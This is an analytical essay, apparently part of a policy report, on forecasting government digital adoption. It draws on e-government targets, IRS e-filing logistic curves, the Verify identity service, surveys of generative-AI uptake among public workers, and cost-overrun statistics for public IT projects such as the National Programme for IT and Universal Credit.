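Officials then had to define "high". The Cabinet Office reasonably argued that no single level could suit every service. It suggested that 3–5% might count as high for a newly launched service whose users were slow to take up technology, and 70–80% for an established business service. Of the 37 key services it assessed, it judged 25 to have high use already, 12 to be on track and none to be off track. Some targets were demanding, such as 80% for registering new companies, but Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after a disabled person, needed only 5% of claims to be made online to meet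 its target. Because the standard varied by service and no service was judged to be off track, the assessment did little to separate good results from bad ones.

Councils had a similar target, and in January 2006 the government announced that they had met it, with 97% of local services accessible online, by phone or by other technology. According to Public Finance's *Town halls manage to e-enable 97% of services* (2006), the remaining 3% faced "legal or operational barriers", which the definition allowed. The minister responsible, Jim Fitzpatrick, boasted that council websites had faster download speeds than those of large companies, but in the same statement he doubted whether download speed was a measure of any real value.

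A count of websites would have been a worse measure. After a decade of uncoordinated growth, the government decided in the mid-2000s to move its public services onto two large sites. By 2007 it had reviewed 951 surplus sites and decided to close 551 of them, so the count was about to fall sharply even though the plan was meant to make services easier to find.

### Germany puts the deadline into law

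Germany wrote its target into law. The Online Access Act of 2017 (*Onlinezugangsgesetz*) required federal, state and municipal governments to offer their administrative services through online portals by the end of 2022. Officials grouped thousands of procedures into 575 bundles. The legal requirement did not make the forecast any better, and most of the bundles were not available nationwide when the deadline passed. An amendment in 2024 set no new general deadline.

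Germany faced a problem that the British central government mostly avoided. Its municipalities run much of the administration, so residents of one town may be able to register a car online while residents of the next cannot. If, for example, 400 of the 575 bundles were online in at least one town and 100 were online in every town, the country would score 70% on the first count and 17% on the second. A forecast of "575 services online" could mean either, and closing the gap between them requires persuading thousands of local offices to adopt a system that somebody else built.

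### Inventories, licences and memoranda

The closest AI equivalent of the British list is the US federal inventory. A presidential order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish their uses of AI every year, and the combined inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. Each entry is a "use case", a purpose for which an agency uses AI or plans to. A pilot in one office counts as one entry, and so does an assistant open to an entire department, much as car tax and the Highways Agency's inbox each counted as one in the British list.

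An AI inventory also has no denominator. Britain tried to list everything government did and count how much of it was online, while an AI inventory lists only the uses that exist. Agencies therefore aren't tempted to shorten the list to raise a percentage, but there is also no total against which to measure their progress. If the number of entries doubles, agencies may have doubled their use of AI, become better at reporting it, or split one use into several. An agency can also list only the uses it knows about. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports that the first chief AI officer at HMRC, the British tax authority, has admitted to being unable to track what the department was using.

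Licences are an even quicker way to raise availability. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for US federal agencies, signed deals that gave every agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 a year, Claude for the same price and Gemini for 47 cents. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State contrasts this with Britain, where the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that year. Each memorandum has a clause protecting future procurement decisions, so none lets a department buy anything. None of the three companies is on the main purchasing frameworks either. Officials can reach the models through existing cloud contracts, but their commercial teams are often unsure whether the rules allow it. Hill's essay introduces a paper supported by the consultancy Accenture, which has an interest in governments buying more technology.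 The comparison still seems fair as far as it goes, because the British memoranda were only statements of intent and gave departments no price or contract.

The American deals still aren't a forecast of use. Because the price is per agency, availability counted by agency can go from zero to 100% on the day of signature, even if no one has logged in. Spending is uninformative too, because an agency with 50 staff pays the same dollar as one with 50,000. A dollar can hardly cover the cost of serving a large agency, and the price probably reflects the suppliers' wish to win customers more than demand from officials. A forecaster who expects the tools to stay available has to guess what agencies will pay at renewal.

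Counts like these are a usable guide to formal availability a year or so ahead, if forecasters mark down departments' own estimates. The British error of 11 points gives a rough idea of how much to subtract. Counts can also show where agencies are starting, which in Britain was with information and services to business. The counts are poor evidence of how many people will use a tool or whether it will save money.

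AI may break the older pattern in one respect. Availability used to limit use, since no motorist could renew a tax disc online until the licensing agency had built the website. Civil servants, however, can open a chatbot without waiting for their department. When Re:State surveyed 1,265 of them, 30% said they used AI in their work, and 59% of those users, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. An official count of AI tools can therefore understate use as well as overstate it, and a British department with no AI licences may already have many users.

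## How long people and offices took to use what was available

A service can be available for years before most people use it. E-filing of American tax returns is the best-documented case, because Congress set a target and a deadline for it and several organizations counted the returns every year.

### Fourteen years instead of nine

Government Executive's *IRS Reaches Electronic Filing Milestone* described e-filing as a 27-year-old project in 2013, which puts its start in about 1986. About 20% of individual returns were filed electronically in July 1998, when Congress set a goal of 80% by 2007. Reaching the first 20% had taken about twelve years, and Congress allowed nine years for the next 60 percentage points.

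The 1998 law also created the IRS Oversight Board, which supervised the agency, and the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee, made up of outside tax and software experts. By 2003 the committee expected the IRS to miss the goal. According to the IRS Oversight Board's *Electronic Filing* (2003), the committee thought the first 50 million e-filers had been fairly easy to attract compared with the 60 million or more still needed.

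The committee was right. The share was about 54% in 2006 (IRS Oversight Board, 2007) and 57.6% in 2007, according to the Board's *Electronic Filing 2008* (2009), so the error in level was 22 percentage points. The share reached 80.4% in 2012, according to the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee's *Annual Report to Congress* (2013). This took 14 years instead of nine, a stretch factor of 14 ÷ 9 = 1.56.

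That score is for individual returns only. In early 2007 the Board approved a new goal of 80% by 2012 for all major returns, including those of businesses and tax-exempt bodies. The share reached only 70.7% in 2012, so the IRS missed the second goal in the year it finally met the first. The goal in the 1998 law, however, covered "tax and information returns". Information returns are reports that employers, banks and others send the IRS about what they have paid people, and they far outnumber tax returns. By 2013 more than 90% of most types came in electronically. Under the law's literal wording, the IRS had probably met the goal by then, and perhaps much earlier.

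People switched to electronic filing sooner when they gained something by it. About 80% of individual tax returns result in a refund, which arrives faster after e-filing, but fewer than 10% of business and tax-exempt returns do. In 2007, only 18.5% of business and tax-exempt returns were filed electronically. The share was below 20% even for employment taxes, which have short, simple forms.

Lack of a computer was rarely the obstacle in the later years. In 2010 taxpayers and professional preparers used software for 91% of returns but e-filed only about 70%, according to *E-Filing Tax Returns* (2011) by GAO, Congress's auditor. So they prepared about a fifth of all returns on a computer, then printed and mailed them. Some software companies charged extra for e-filing, and two of the largest dropped the fee only in 2008. In a 2006 survey sponsored by the Board, nearly half of paper filers said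 they were not comfortable filing electronically.

### The logistic curve

The share of returns filed electronically followed an S-shaped path, and the simplest formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *p* is the share using the service in year *t*, *m* is the year in which the share reaches one half, and *k* sets the speed. The term exp(*x*) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The curve follows from assuming that the number of people who switch each year is proportional both to the number who have already switched and to the number who have not. Few people switch at first because there are few users to learn from, and few switch at the end because hardly anyone is left to switch. The share grows fastest when it reaches one half, by about *k*/4 a year.

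Forecasters like the curve because it becomes a straight line when shares are converted to log-odds. The odds of a share *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a share of 80% has odds of 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On the curve, the log-odds equal *k*(*t* − *m*), which rises by *k* every year, so two observations are enough to determine the curve.

For e-filing, the calculation runs as follows:

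1. In 1998 the share was 20%, so the odds were 0.25 and the log-odds −1.39.
2. In 2006 the share was 54%, so the odds were 1.17 and the log-odds 0.16.
3. The log-odds rose by 1.55 in eight years, so *k* is about 0.19 a year.
4. At 80% the log-odds are 1.39, which is 2.77 above the 1998 level. At 0.19 a year, that takes 14.3 years, so the curve reaches 80% in 2012.

Congress's target of going from 20% to 80% in nine years would have required *k* = 2.77 ÷ 9 = 0.31, or a peak gain of nearly 8 percentage points a year. The actual gain peaked at about 5 points a year.

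A curve drawn through two points always fits those two, so the test is how well it matches the other years. The observed shares for 2005 to 2010 come from GAO's *Electronic Tax Return Filing* (2011). They are one or two percentage points higher than the Board's figures, so the 2006 row doesn't match exactly.

| Year | Curve through 1998 and 2006 | Observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 49% | 50.7% | GAO |
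| 2006 | 54% | 56.0% | GAO |
| 2007 | 59% | 59.2% | GAO |
| 2008 | 63% | 59.9% | GAO |
| 2009 | 68% | 68.5% | GAO |
| 2010 | 72% | 70.5% | GAO |
| 2011 | 76% | 79% | GAO |
| 2012 | 79% | 80.4% | Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee |

The miss in 2008 happened because Congress sent out stimulus payments that year, and more than 14 million people who normally had no reason to file had to send in a return to get one. Nearly all of them filed on paper. The Board estimated that the share filed electronically would otherwise have been a few points over 60%. The curve gives 98% for 2026, against the 97.6% the IRS had counted by 1 May, although any S-shaped curve would be close so near its upper limit.

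A forecaster could have drawn this line in early 2007 and predicted the right year for the 80% mark. The legislators couldn't have drawn it in 1998 from a single observation, so they had to base their assumed speed of adoption on something else. The forecast also depends on the share of taxpayers assumed to switch eventually, which the formula above sets at 100%. If a forecaster in 2007 had assumed that 10% would never e-file, the same two observations would have put the 80% mark in 2014.

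In the Board's figures, the electronic share of returns done by paid preparers rose from around 27% in 1998 to the low-to-mid 70s in 2008. Among people who did their own taxes, it rose from 12% to nearly 50%. (Both 2008 figures leave out the stimulus returns.) The logistic slope is about 0.2 a year for both groups, but people who did their own taxes were about five years behind the professionals. An average can hide a lag like this, and a forecaster who has data only on the leading group will predict adoption by everyone else several years too early.

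### What the duty on preparers changed

E-filing was partly mandatory by the end. In 2008 the law still barred the IRS from requiring individuals to e-file, according to Nextgov's *Oversight board* (2008). In November 2009 Congress required anyone paid to prepare more than ten individual returns a year to e-file them. The IRS applied this requirement to preparers with 100 or more returns in 2011 and to the rest in 2012.

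In 2011 the share of tax preparers' returns filed electronically rose by about 11 points to 89%, four times the usual yearly gain in log-odds. Unlike preparers, people who did their own taxes had no duty to file electronically, but their share also rose faster than usual, by about 7 points to 71%. IRS forecasters thought this was partly because the agency had stopped mailing paper forms to taxpayers. So the duty explains some of the jump, and probably most of it among preparers, but nobody had separated the causes.

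The duty and the other changes of 2011 had only a small effect on the date. A line through 1998 and 2010, before the duty began, has a slope of 0.188 and reaches 80% late in 2012, which means the 2013 season because most people file in spring. Without the changes, the stretch factor would have been about 15 ÷ 9 = 1.67. The curve through 1998 and 2006 gave the right year partly by luck, because uptake had fallen slightly behind it by 2010 and then caught up.

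The IRS's forecasts of the effect of its own rule were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, first too high and then too low. It initially projected e-filed shares of 82% for 2011 and 84% for 2012. Its lawyers then noticed that the law applied to preparers who "file" returns, which exempted those who gave clients a finished paper return to mail. The IRS cut its projections to 75% and 77%, but the actual shares were 79% and 80.4%. Clients could still insist on paper, and preparers gave the client's choice as the reason on 82% of the 1.5 million forms explaining why they had not e-filed.

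Even so, an error of 4 points is small next to Congress's 22. The IRS was working from a decade of annual counts, and its earlier two-year projections of the number of e-filed returns had been off by an average of 2.45%.

### A service that departments could ignore

Verify, the British government's online identity service, was much further from its forecast. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds shared systems for departments, opened it to public trials in October 2014. A user proved their identity once to a private company, such as Barclays or Experian, and could then log in to services across government. GDS forecast that 25 million people would use it by 2020. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compared the forecasts with the sign-ups, in millions:

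| Date | Forecast of October 2015 | Forecast of October 2016 | Signed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| April 2018 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| October 2018 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| April 2020 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 5.4 (auditors' projection) |

By October 2016 GDS knew that sign-ups were running at about half the expected level. It cut its forecast for April 2018 almost in half but left the figure for April 2020 unchanged. The new forecast required the number of users to grow 14-fold between April 2017 and April 2020, compared with 6-fold in the old one. On a logistic curve, a slow start is evidence of a lower slope or a later midpoint, and either one means reaching the target later.

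Verify never reached the forecast 25 million users. It issued its last identity shortly before Christmas 2022, and *GOV.UK One Login* (Jones, 2023) gives its lifetime total as 10 million users on 27 services. GDS closed it at 40% of the forecast, so no stretch factor can be calculated. Extrapolating the 2018 sign-up rate, a much cruder method, would have been more accurate. About 30,000 people a week signed up that year, and adding that number every week to the 3.6 million users of February 2019 gives 9.6 million by the end of 2022.

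The number of users depended on how many services joined and how many applicants passed the identity check, and GDS overestimated both. It expected 46 services by March 2018, but only 19 had joined by February 2019. It expected 90% of applicants to succeed, but 48% did. Multiplying the forecast of 25 million users by 19/46 and 48/90 gives 5.5 million, almost exactly what the auditors projected for 2020. The match is partly a coincidence, because services differ greatly in size, but it shows how two shortfalls of about half can together reduce a forecast to about a fifth.

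Departments did not have to use Verify. HMRC kept its own login system, partly because Verify could not handle businesses or agents acting for other people. Eleven of the 19 services that used Verify also had another way to log in. The public made little use of Verify mainly because they rarely needed it, and many of those who did need it failed the identity check. Only 38% of people claiming Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, could prove their identity through Verify, while the benefits department had planned on 90%.

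The government took a different approach with Verify's replacement, One Login, which it intended to make mandatory for departments, according to Computer Weekly. Only eight services used One Login in June 2023, but by March 2026 GDS (2026) counted more than 220 services and 16.6 million users. One Login grew faster than Verify on both measures, though the user totals may not be strictly comparable, because One Login's total can include people who have an account but have not proved their identity.

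### Compulsory post in Denmark

Denmark required citizens to use digital government services. Jansen et al., in *First Choice, Free Choice or No Choice*, attribute this to disappointment with earlier e-government strategies, which had produced few tangible benefits. The slogan of the 2011 to 2015 strategy was "those that can, must". In June 2012 parliament passed a law on digital post, which required businesses from 2013 and everyone over 15 from 2014 to receive official letters in an online mailbox, according to the Agency for Digital Government.

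Denmark enrolled people in Digital Post automatically unless they obtained an exemption. By March 2015 about 4.2 million people were enrolled and half a million were exempt (CPH Post's *Quarter of a million people ignoring their digital post* (2015)), so 89% of those covered had a mailbox within about a year. American taxpayers took more than 25 years to reach that share with e-filing. In the first quarter of 2026, 4,860,331 people were registered and 238,479 were exempt, which put the Danish share at 95% (Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*).

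Enrolment, though, is closer to availability than to use. A quarter of a million people, about 6% of those enrolled, were not reading their letters in 2015, according to a CPH Post headline. Public bodies also took a long time to move their own letters online. They sent 47.9 million digital letters in 2014 and 253.8 million in 2025, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site. Some of that growth may come from an increase in letters overall, but a fivefold rise over eleven years suggests that many offices were still sending paper long after citizens had digital mailboxes.

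When the law actually requires people to use a digital service, the useful things to forecast are when the requirement will take effect and who will be exempt. The usual adoption curve is of little help, because individuals do not decide when to switch. In Denmark, about three years passed between the strategy and the requirement for citizens.

### Generative AI among public workers

Public sector staff could use generative AI without waiting for their government to introduce it, and surveys suggest its use rose much faster than that of e-filing. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 938 British workers in the health service, schools, universities, social care and emergency services. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, 22% of them were using a generative AI system at work. E-filing took about twelve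 years to reach a similar share.

In March 2025 some of the same researchers surveyed 3,362 public workers in ten countries. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of the 999 British respondents had used generative AI at work. The log-odds of use rose from −1.27 to 0.20 in 16 months, or 1.10 a year, which is 5.7 times the rate for e-filing.

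The 22% counts only current users, while the 55% also includes people who had tried the tools and stopped. Esnaashari and colleagues give the split only for AI of all kinds in all regions together, where 74% had used it and 63% still did. If British users of generative AI stopped at the same rate, about 47% were current users in March 2025. That would make the slope 0.85, or 4.4 times that of e-filing.

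| Case | Start | End | Slope per year | Years from 20% to 80% at that slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-filing, as Congress planned it | 20% in 1998 | 80% in 2007 | 0.31 | 9 |
| E-filing, as it happened | 20% in 1998 | 54% in 2006 | 0.19 | 14 |
| Generative AI, including past users | 22% in 2023 | 55% in 2025 | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| Generative AI, current users (estimate) | 22% in 2023 | 47% in 2025 | 0.85 | 3.3 |

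Both surveys recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete online questionnaires, and such people are probably quicker than their colleagues to try a chatbot. That would make both percentages too high. The slope could still be right, because the two errors cancel if, for instance, panel members' odds of using AI are twice those of other workers in both years. But the bias could have shrunk or grown between the surveys, and nobody has measured it.

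The change in the mix of jobs surveyed probably made the rise look smaller than it was, because staff in schools and universities are among the heaviest users and made up 43% of the 2023 sample but 29% of the British sample in 2025. All the answers are self-reported, and the researchers did not weight the results to match the workforce.

Re:State's figure for civil servants is much lower, at 30%, from a survey that Hill dates to 2025. If 22% of civil servants were using AI in November 2023, as in the other survey, the slope would be between 0.20 and 0.36 a year, depending on the month of the 2025 survey. That range runs from the actual speed of e-filing to slightly more than the speed Congress wanted. The comparison is poor because it combines data on nurses and teachers in one year with data on civil servants in another, and the two surveys may have asked different questions. But it shows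 that the estimate of four to six times depends on a single panel.

The IRS also counted returns, so someone who e-filed once and went back to paper dropped out of the figure the following year. The AI surveys count people, and someone who drafts one email a month with a chatbot counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Comparing frequent use is fairer. In 2023, almost 60% of users, or about 13% of all respondents, used the tools daily or weekly. In 2025, between 65% and 80% of users did, depending on the region. If the same range holds for the estimated 47% of British respondents who currently use the tools, 30% to 37% of all British respondents are frequent users. That gives a slope of 0.8 to 1.0, still more than four times that of e-filing. People trying the tools once therefore don't explain most of the rise, although a weekly user may still do most of their job without them.

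Two observations are too few to show whether adoption follows a logistic curve, but they do allow a forecast that can be checked. If the slope held, 80% of the British public workers on the panel would have used generative AI at least once by about April 2026, and 80% would be current users by around the end of 2026. Both dates would be later if adoption levels off below 100%. Only 49% of workers in social welfare and housing, across all the regions surveyed, had used generative AI in 2025, and both dates depend on groups like this one catching up, as Americans who did their own taxes did.

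### Staff ahead of their employers

Esnaashari and colleagues also asked respondents whether their organisation had adopted AI. In Britain 36% said it had, while 55% had used generative AI themselves. The figures were 32% and 70% in the United States, and just over 50% and 84% in South Africa. The gap was widest in the seven EU countries surveyed, at 19% and 65%. So at least 46% of the EU respondents had used generative AI without being aware that their employer had adopted any.

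The comparison between regions is weak. The EU sample had only 568 people, all of whom answered in English, and 41% of them were under 30, compared with 12% in Britain. The gap within each region is more reliable because the same people answered both questions. But some workers may not know what their employer has bought, and "adopted" could mean anything from a small pilot to a tool available to all staff.

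Writing emails was the most common task among individual users, done by more than 70% of them, and working directly with the public was the least common in every profession. Most of this use happens within the old procedures, much as millions of Americans used tax software and then mailed a printed form. Time savings reported by staff do not establish whether their agency benefits.

The 36% doesn't show how fast organisations adopted, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Tax returns offer a rough guide to how organisations and individuals differ. Between 1998 and 2007, the electronic share of individual returns rose from 20% to 57.6%, a slope of 0.19, while the share of business and tax-exempt returns rose from 11.6% to 18.5%, a slope of 0.06. Organisations adopted e-filing about a third as fast as individuals, with the same tax agency. That ratio may be too low for other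 technologies, because businesses had less to gain, since few were owed refunds, and the IRS introduced its modern e-filing systems for some of their forms only late in the period.

If British public bodies adopted AI as fast as their staff did, the share of workers who say their organisation has adopted it would rise from 36% in March 2025 to 80% by about the end of 2026. At a third of that speed, it would reach 80% in about 2030.

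## Cost, delay and cancellation in large government IT projects

A public worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but an agency that wants to use AI in its tax or benefit records usually has to commission a project first, with a budget and an end date. Both are forecasts, and because public bodies have to account for them afterwards, researchers have been able to check the accuracy of thousands of them.

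### What 1,355 public projects cost

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), a study supported by the consultancy McKinsey, compared budgets with actual costs for 1,355 public sector IT projects. The data came from freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments, reports by GAO and similar auditors abroad, and public bodies' own project documents. The projects had an average budget of $130 million and an average length of 35 months.

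The typical project in the sample kept to its budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% of projects overran their budgets by more than 25%, and the median overrun in that group was 130%. Most risk models assume that overruns follow a normal distribution, which would put fewer than 0.7% of projects outside the range from 30% under budget to 25% over it. The share of projects above that range alone was at least 25 times that 0.7%.

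Of the projects, 18% were outliers, 31% stayed within the normal range, and 51% were what Budzier and Flyvbjerg call "starved", because governments cut their budgets, typically by 75%. Calling the project with no overrun "typical" is generous, since it belongs to the 31% and represents fewer than one project in three. A project that loses three quarters of its money probably delivers less than planned in its business case, yet the cut appears as a saving in overrun figures.

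Most agencies run several projects at once. If each has an 18% chance of becoming an outlier, the chance that none of ten projects does is 0.82^10, or 14%. The chance of at least one outlier is 86%, and the chance of two or more is 56%. This calculation assumes the projects are independent, but projects in the same agency share managers, suppliers and old databases, so trouble in one probably goes with trouble in others. That makes it somewhat more likely than 14% that an agency has no outliers, but when it does have them, it tends to have more.

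Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each extra year of a project's length added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. Outliers made up 41% of data management projects and 21% of e-government projects. Projects that their own staff described as unique were three times as likely to become outliers. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also found more outliers among projects using standard software (24% in their summary, 26% in their chart) than among those using bespoke software (18%).

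The earlier article *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects. One in six projects overran by 200% on average. That sixth accounts for the entire average overrun, because one sixth of 200 is 33, which is more than 27. The other five sixths must therefore have come in slightly under budget as a group.

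### Why the average keeps rising

In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects that ended between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and half from companies. They had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, and public projects cost 2.1 times theirs.

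They found that the large overruns follow a power law. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share costing more than *x* times the estimate is roughly

*S*(*x*) = (2/*x*)^*a*

where *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller *a* means a fatter tail, that is, more extreme results. The best fit was *a* = 1.3. (The 2022 paper prints 2.3 because it gives the exponent of the density function, which is always one higher.) Each time *x* doubles, the share of projects above it falls to 41% of what it was. On a bell curve the share would collapse much faster.

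Of all 4,677 IT projects, 495 (10.6%) fell in this tail, meaning they cost more than twice their estimate. The paper originally gave 26.5%, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of all projects. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that 26.5% is the share of the 1,870 projects that overran at all. Combining the 10.6% with the fitted curve, we would expect about 106 of every 1,000 projects to cost more than twice the estimate, 43 more than four times, 13 more than ten times and 5 more than twenty times.

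The exponent determines whether the average overrun is meaningful. If projects are grouped into those that cost 2 to 4 times their estimate, 4 to 8 times, 8 to 16 times and so on, the multiples double from each band to the next, while the number of projects falls at a rate set by the exponent.

- If *a* = 1.3, each band has 41% as many projects as the last, so it adds 2 × 0.41 = 0.81 times as much to the average. The additions shrink and the average settles at a finite value.
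- If *a* = 1, each band has half as many projects, so it adds exactly as much as the last. The total has no limit.
- If *a* is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

Any set of real projects has an average, but with an exponent of 1 or less, that average does not settle down as the set grows. It drifts upwards, jumping with each new largest overrun, so the average of fifty past projects will usually be too low. Even with an exponent of 1.3, the largest overrun grows about sixfold for every tenfold increase in the number of projects.

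*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compares IT with 22 other project types and concludes that only IT cost overruns have a tail exponent of 1 or less. If so, IT overruns have no finite mean, and planners cannot rely on the average of past ones.

That conclusion is probably too strong if taken literally. In the 2022 data the exponent fell below 1 only when the analysis was limited to projects costing at least 7 times their estimate, which by the fitted curve would be about a hundred of the 4,677. Ratios also give a tiny job the same weight as a huge one. The largest overrun in the sample, 280 times the estimate, was a workflow change budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, an amount too small to matter in a national budget. Governments also cancel projects long before their costs can grow without limit. It is safer to conclude that an average from a few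 dozen past projects is little help in predicting the next one, and that the median and the size of the tail are both worth knowing.

Other features of the sample have the opposite effect, making the record look better than it was. Only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to share data, and firms that keep good records probably manage projects better than firms that don't. The sample also leaves out every project that its owner terminated.

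The larger sample did not confirm the warning about standard software. Enterprise resource planning systems, packaged programs for running an organisation's finances, staff and stock, cost on average 1.3 times their estimates, the lowest ratio of any type. The tail of cost overruns did not differ significantly between small and large projects, or between government agencies and firms.

### How one fault spreads

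The 2022 paper offers an explanation for the power law, borrowed from models of forest fires. In those models, the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many other groups of trees stand next to the one it hits. Similarly, a problem in one component of an IT system can force changes in every component that depends on it.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated project of 300 components, each costing one unit. Of these, 148 had nothing depending on them, 150 had between one and five dependents, one had 25 and one had 75. The program picked a component at random and gave it an extra cost of between 0.1 and 280 units. It then added the same extra cost to every component that depended on the first, directly or through other components. The researchers ran the simulation 5,000 times.

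Suppose the fault costs 10 units in each component it reaches. If it occurs in a component with no dependents, the project costs 310 units instead of 300, an overrun of 3%. If it occurs in the component with 75 dependents and spreads to all of them, 76 components each cost 10 units more, and the project costs 1,060 units, or 3.5 times its budget. The fault will usually spread further, because the average component has 1.5 dependents, and a fault that passes to more than one other component at each step tends to keep spreading.

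The simulated overruns had a tail similar to that of the real ones, with an exponent of about 1.5. This makes the mechanism plausible, but it is weak evidence that real overruns arise this way. The researchers chose the number of dependents and took the maximum fault of 280 units from the overruns they were trying to explain. They also assumed that a fault costs as much in the tenth component as in the first, and they left out the project team, which would stop some faults from spreading in a real project.

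The 2025 paper suggests two further causes: systems custom-built for one user and hasty decisions at the start. Its remedy for the first is modularity, which means building a system from parts that work separately. This follows directly from the simulation, since a project whose parts don't depend on each other can still have many faults, but each one stays small.

### Three British programmes

#### The benefit payment card

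In May 1996 the Benefits Agency and the Post Office's counter business signed a seven-year, £1 billion contract with a supplier, ICL. It was to automate some 20,000 post offices and replace paper order books and giro cheques with a payment card for 17 million people, who received 760 million payments a year. Problems came up that July, two months before development was due to start, and by the end of the year the partners had extended development from seven months to twelve. A trial of child benefit payments began at ten post offices in October 1996, but the card never reached national use. When ministers abandoned the card in May 1999, the software was unfinished and the project was forecast to finish three years late and 30% over budget, according to Budzier and Flyvbjerg.

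The benefits card's 30% overrun barely makes it an outlier in the sample, even though the project delivered nothing to the people it was meant for. The loss is usually put at £1 billion, but the Commons Public Accounts Committee said in December 2001 that the project had wasted more than that. Its chairman also complained about the "very laboured process of actually putting it out of its misery" (Public Finance, *Benefits card failure a sorry tale of £1bn waste, says the PAC*, 2001).

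The £1 billion total mixes different kinds of loss. The Independent put the cost at £427 million for the Department of Social Security and £571 million for the Post Office, or £998 million in all. The National Audit Office's *The cancellation of the benefits payment card project* breaks down the department's share into £127 million of wasted development and more than £300 million of benefit fraud that the card was expected to prevent. So nearly a third of the total was savings forecast in the business case, and the cancellation left that forecast untested. The total also leaves out £180 million that ICL wrote off.

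The other half of the project, the automated counters, went ahead and became Horizon. The Post Office later used Horizon's faulty accounts to prosecute hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters. Measuring a project only up to its delivery date leaves out this kind of harm.

#### The National Programme for IT

The National Programme for IT began in 2002. Its central promise was an electronic care record for every patient in England by 2010. A few large suppliers would each install systems across whole regions of the health service. The government first announced £2.3 billion over three years. In 2006 the National Audit Office put the full cost at £12.4 billion over ten years, but the two figures cover different periods and different spending, so the difference isn't an overrun.

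In 2008 the auditors expected the care records to arrive in 2014–15, about four years late. Two of the four main regional suppliers, Accenture and Fujitsu, had already left. In 2011 the auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on the detailed care records had not been value for money. That September the government announced it would dismantle the programme. Other parts of the programme had worked, including a broadband network for the health service and a system for storing X-rays digitally.

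In 2013 the estimated cost of the whole NHS National Programme for IT, including the systems that survived, was £9.8 billion, about 21% less than the 2006 figure of £12.4 billion. The price bases differ a little, but the cost fell mainly because the health service got much less than it had ordered. A database that records only budget and cost would therefore show the best-known failure in British public IT as a project that came in under budget.

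#### Universal Credit

Universal Credit replaced six benefits and tax credits with a single monthly payment. The government published its plan in November 2010 and expected to start in October 2013 and finish moving claimants by October 2017. In early 2013 government reviewers found serious problems, and the Department for Work and Pensions had to rethink the programme. In September 2013 the National Audit Office reported that the department had spent £425 million by April, out of a planned £2.4 billion, and had written off £34 million of software. The department then built a second system with its own staff while the suppliers' system kept running.

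By early 2018, after the planned completion date, Universal Credit had about 10% of its expected final number of claimants, about 90 percentage points short of the plan. The department was still moving people from the old benefits in 2025. The move took more than fourteen years, more than twice the nearly seven years planned. Software problems don't explain all of the delay, since later governments postponed some moves to protect claimants or to save money.

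Unlike the card, Universal Credit ended up working. In the second half of March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the department received about 950,000 claims, and the system handled them. An official assessing the programme in 2013, 2018 and 2020 would have reached a different verdict each time. The 2010 forecast of the date was wrong in all three years, but a forecast that the system would never work would also have been wrong.

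### Denmark and Norway did better on cost

A central unit of the Danish government reviews IT projects above a certain size, and all of them must report their budgets and results in the same way. Researchers can therefore study a set of cases that does not depend on who volunteers or which failures make the news. *Spotlight on the Positives*, by Alami, Madsen and Krancher, describes 54 of these projects, which finished between 2011 and 2020. Costs ranged from 52.3% under budget to 168.7% over, and 23 projects came in under budget. *Better than you think?* (2021), which covers the same sample, concluded that cost and schedule overruns were much lower than earlier research had reported.

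Finansministeriet's *Budgetredegørelse for udgiftspolitisk styring af it-området* (2023), a review by the Danish finance ministry, examined 100 government IT projects that were running or finished between 2018 and 2022. It set them beside the IT projects in Flyvbjerg's own database:

| | Danish projects | Flyvbjerg's database |
|---|---|---|
| Average overrun | 16% | 73% |
| Share more than 50% over budget | 11% | 18% |
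| Average overrun among those | 124% | 447% |

Chance could explain some of the gap. If the 10.6% from the 2022 study applied to Denmark, about 11 of the 100 projects would have more than doubled in cost. The ministry found seven, which is well within the range expected by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the absence of more extreme overruns. The worst Danish project overran by 268%. Under the fitted power law, about five in every 100 projects would overrun by more than that, and the probability of seeing none would be below 1%.

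This evidence is limited because five of the seven projects were still running, so their costs could still rise. The ministry also left out one of the tax ministry's projects because its review process made it hard to compare with the others. When overruns have a fat tail, one omitted case can matter more than the other 99. *PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig, 2025) gives draft figures for six large Danish projects from roughly the same years, one of which overran by 402%.

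Svejvig also groups the projects by size and adds 13 large projects from Norway. The column showing the average without the worst project was calculated from the published averages and maximums.

| Projects | Number | Average overrun | Median | Average without the worst project | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, above 200 million kroner, before or outside the national project model | 8 | 110% | 84% | 81% | 25 months |
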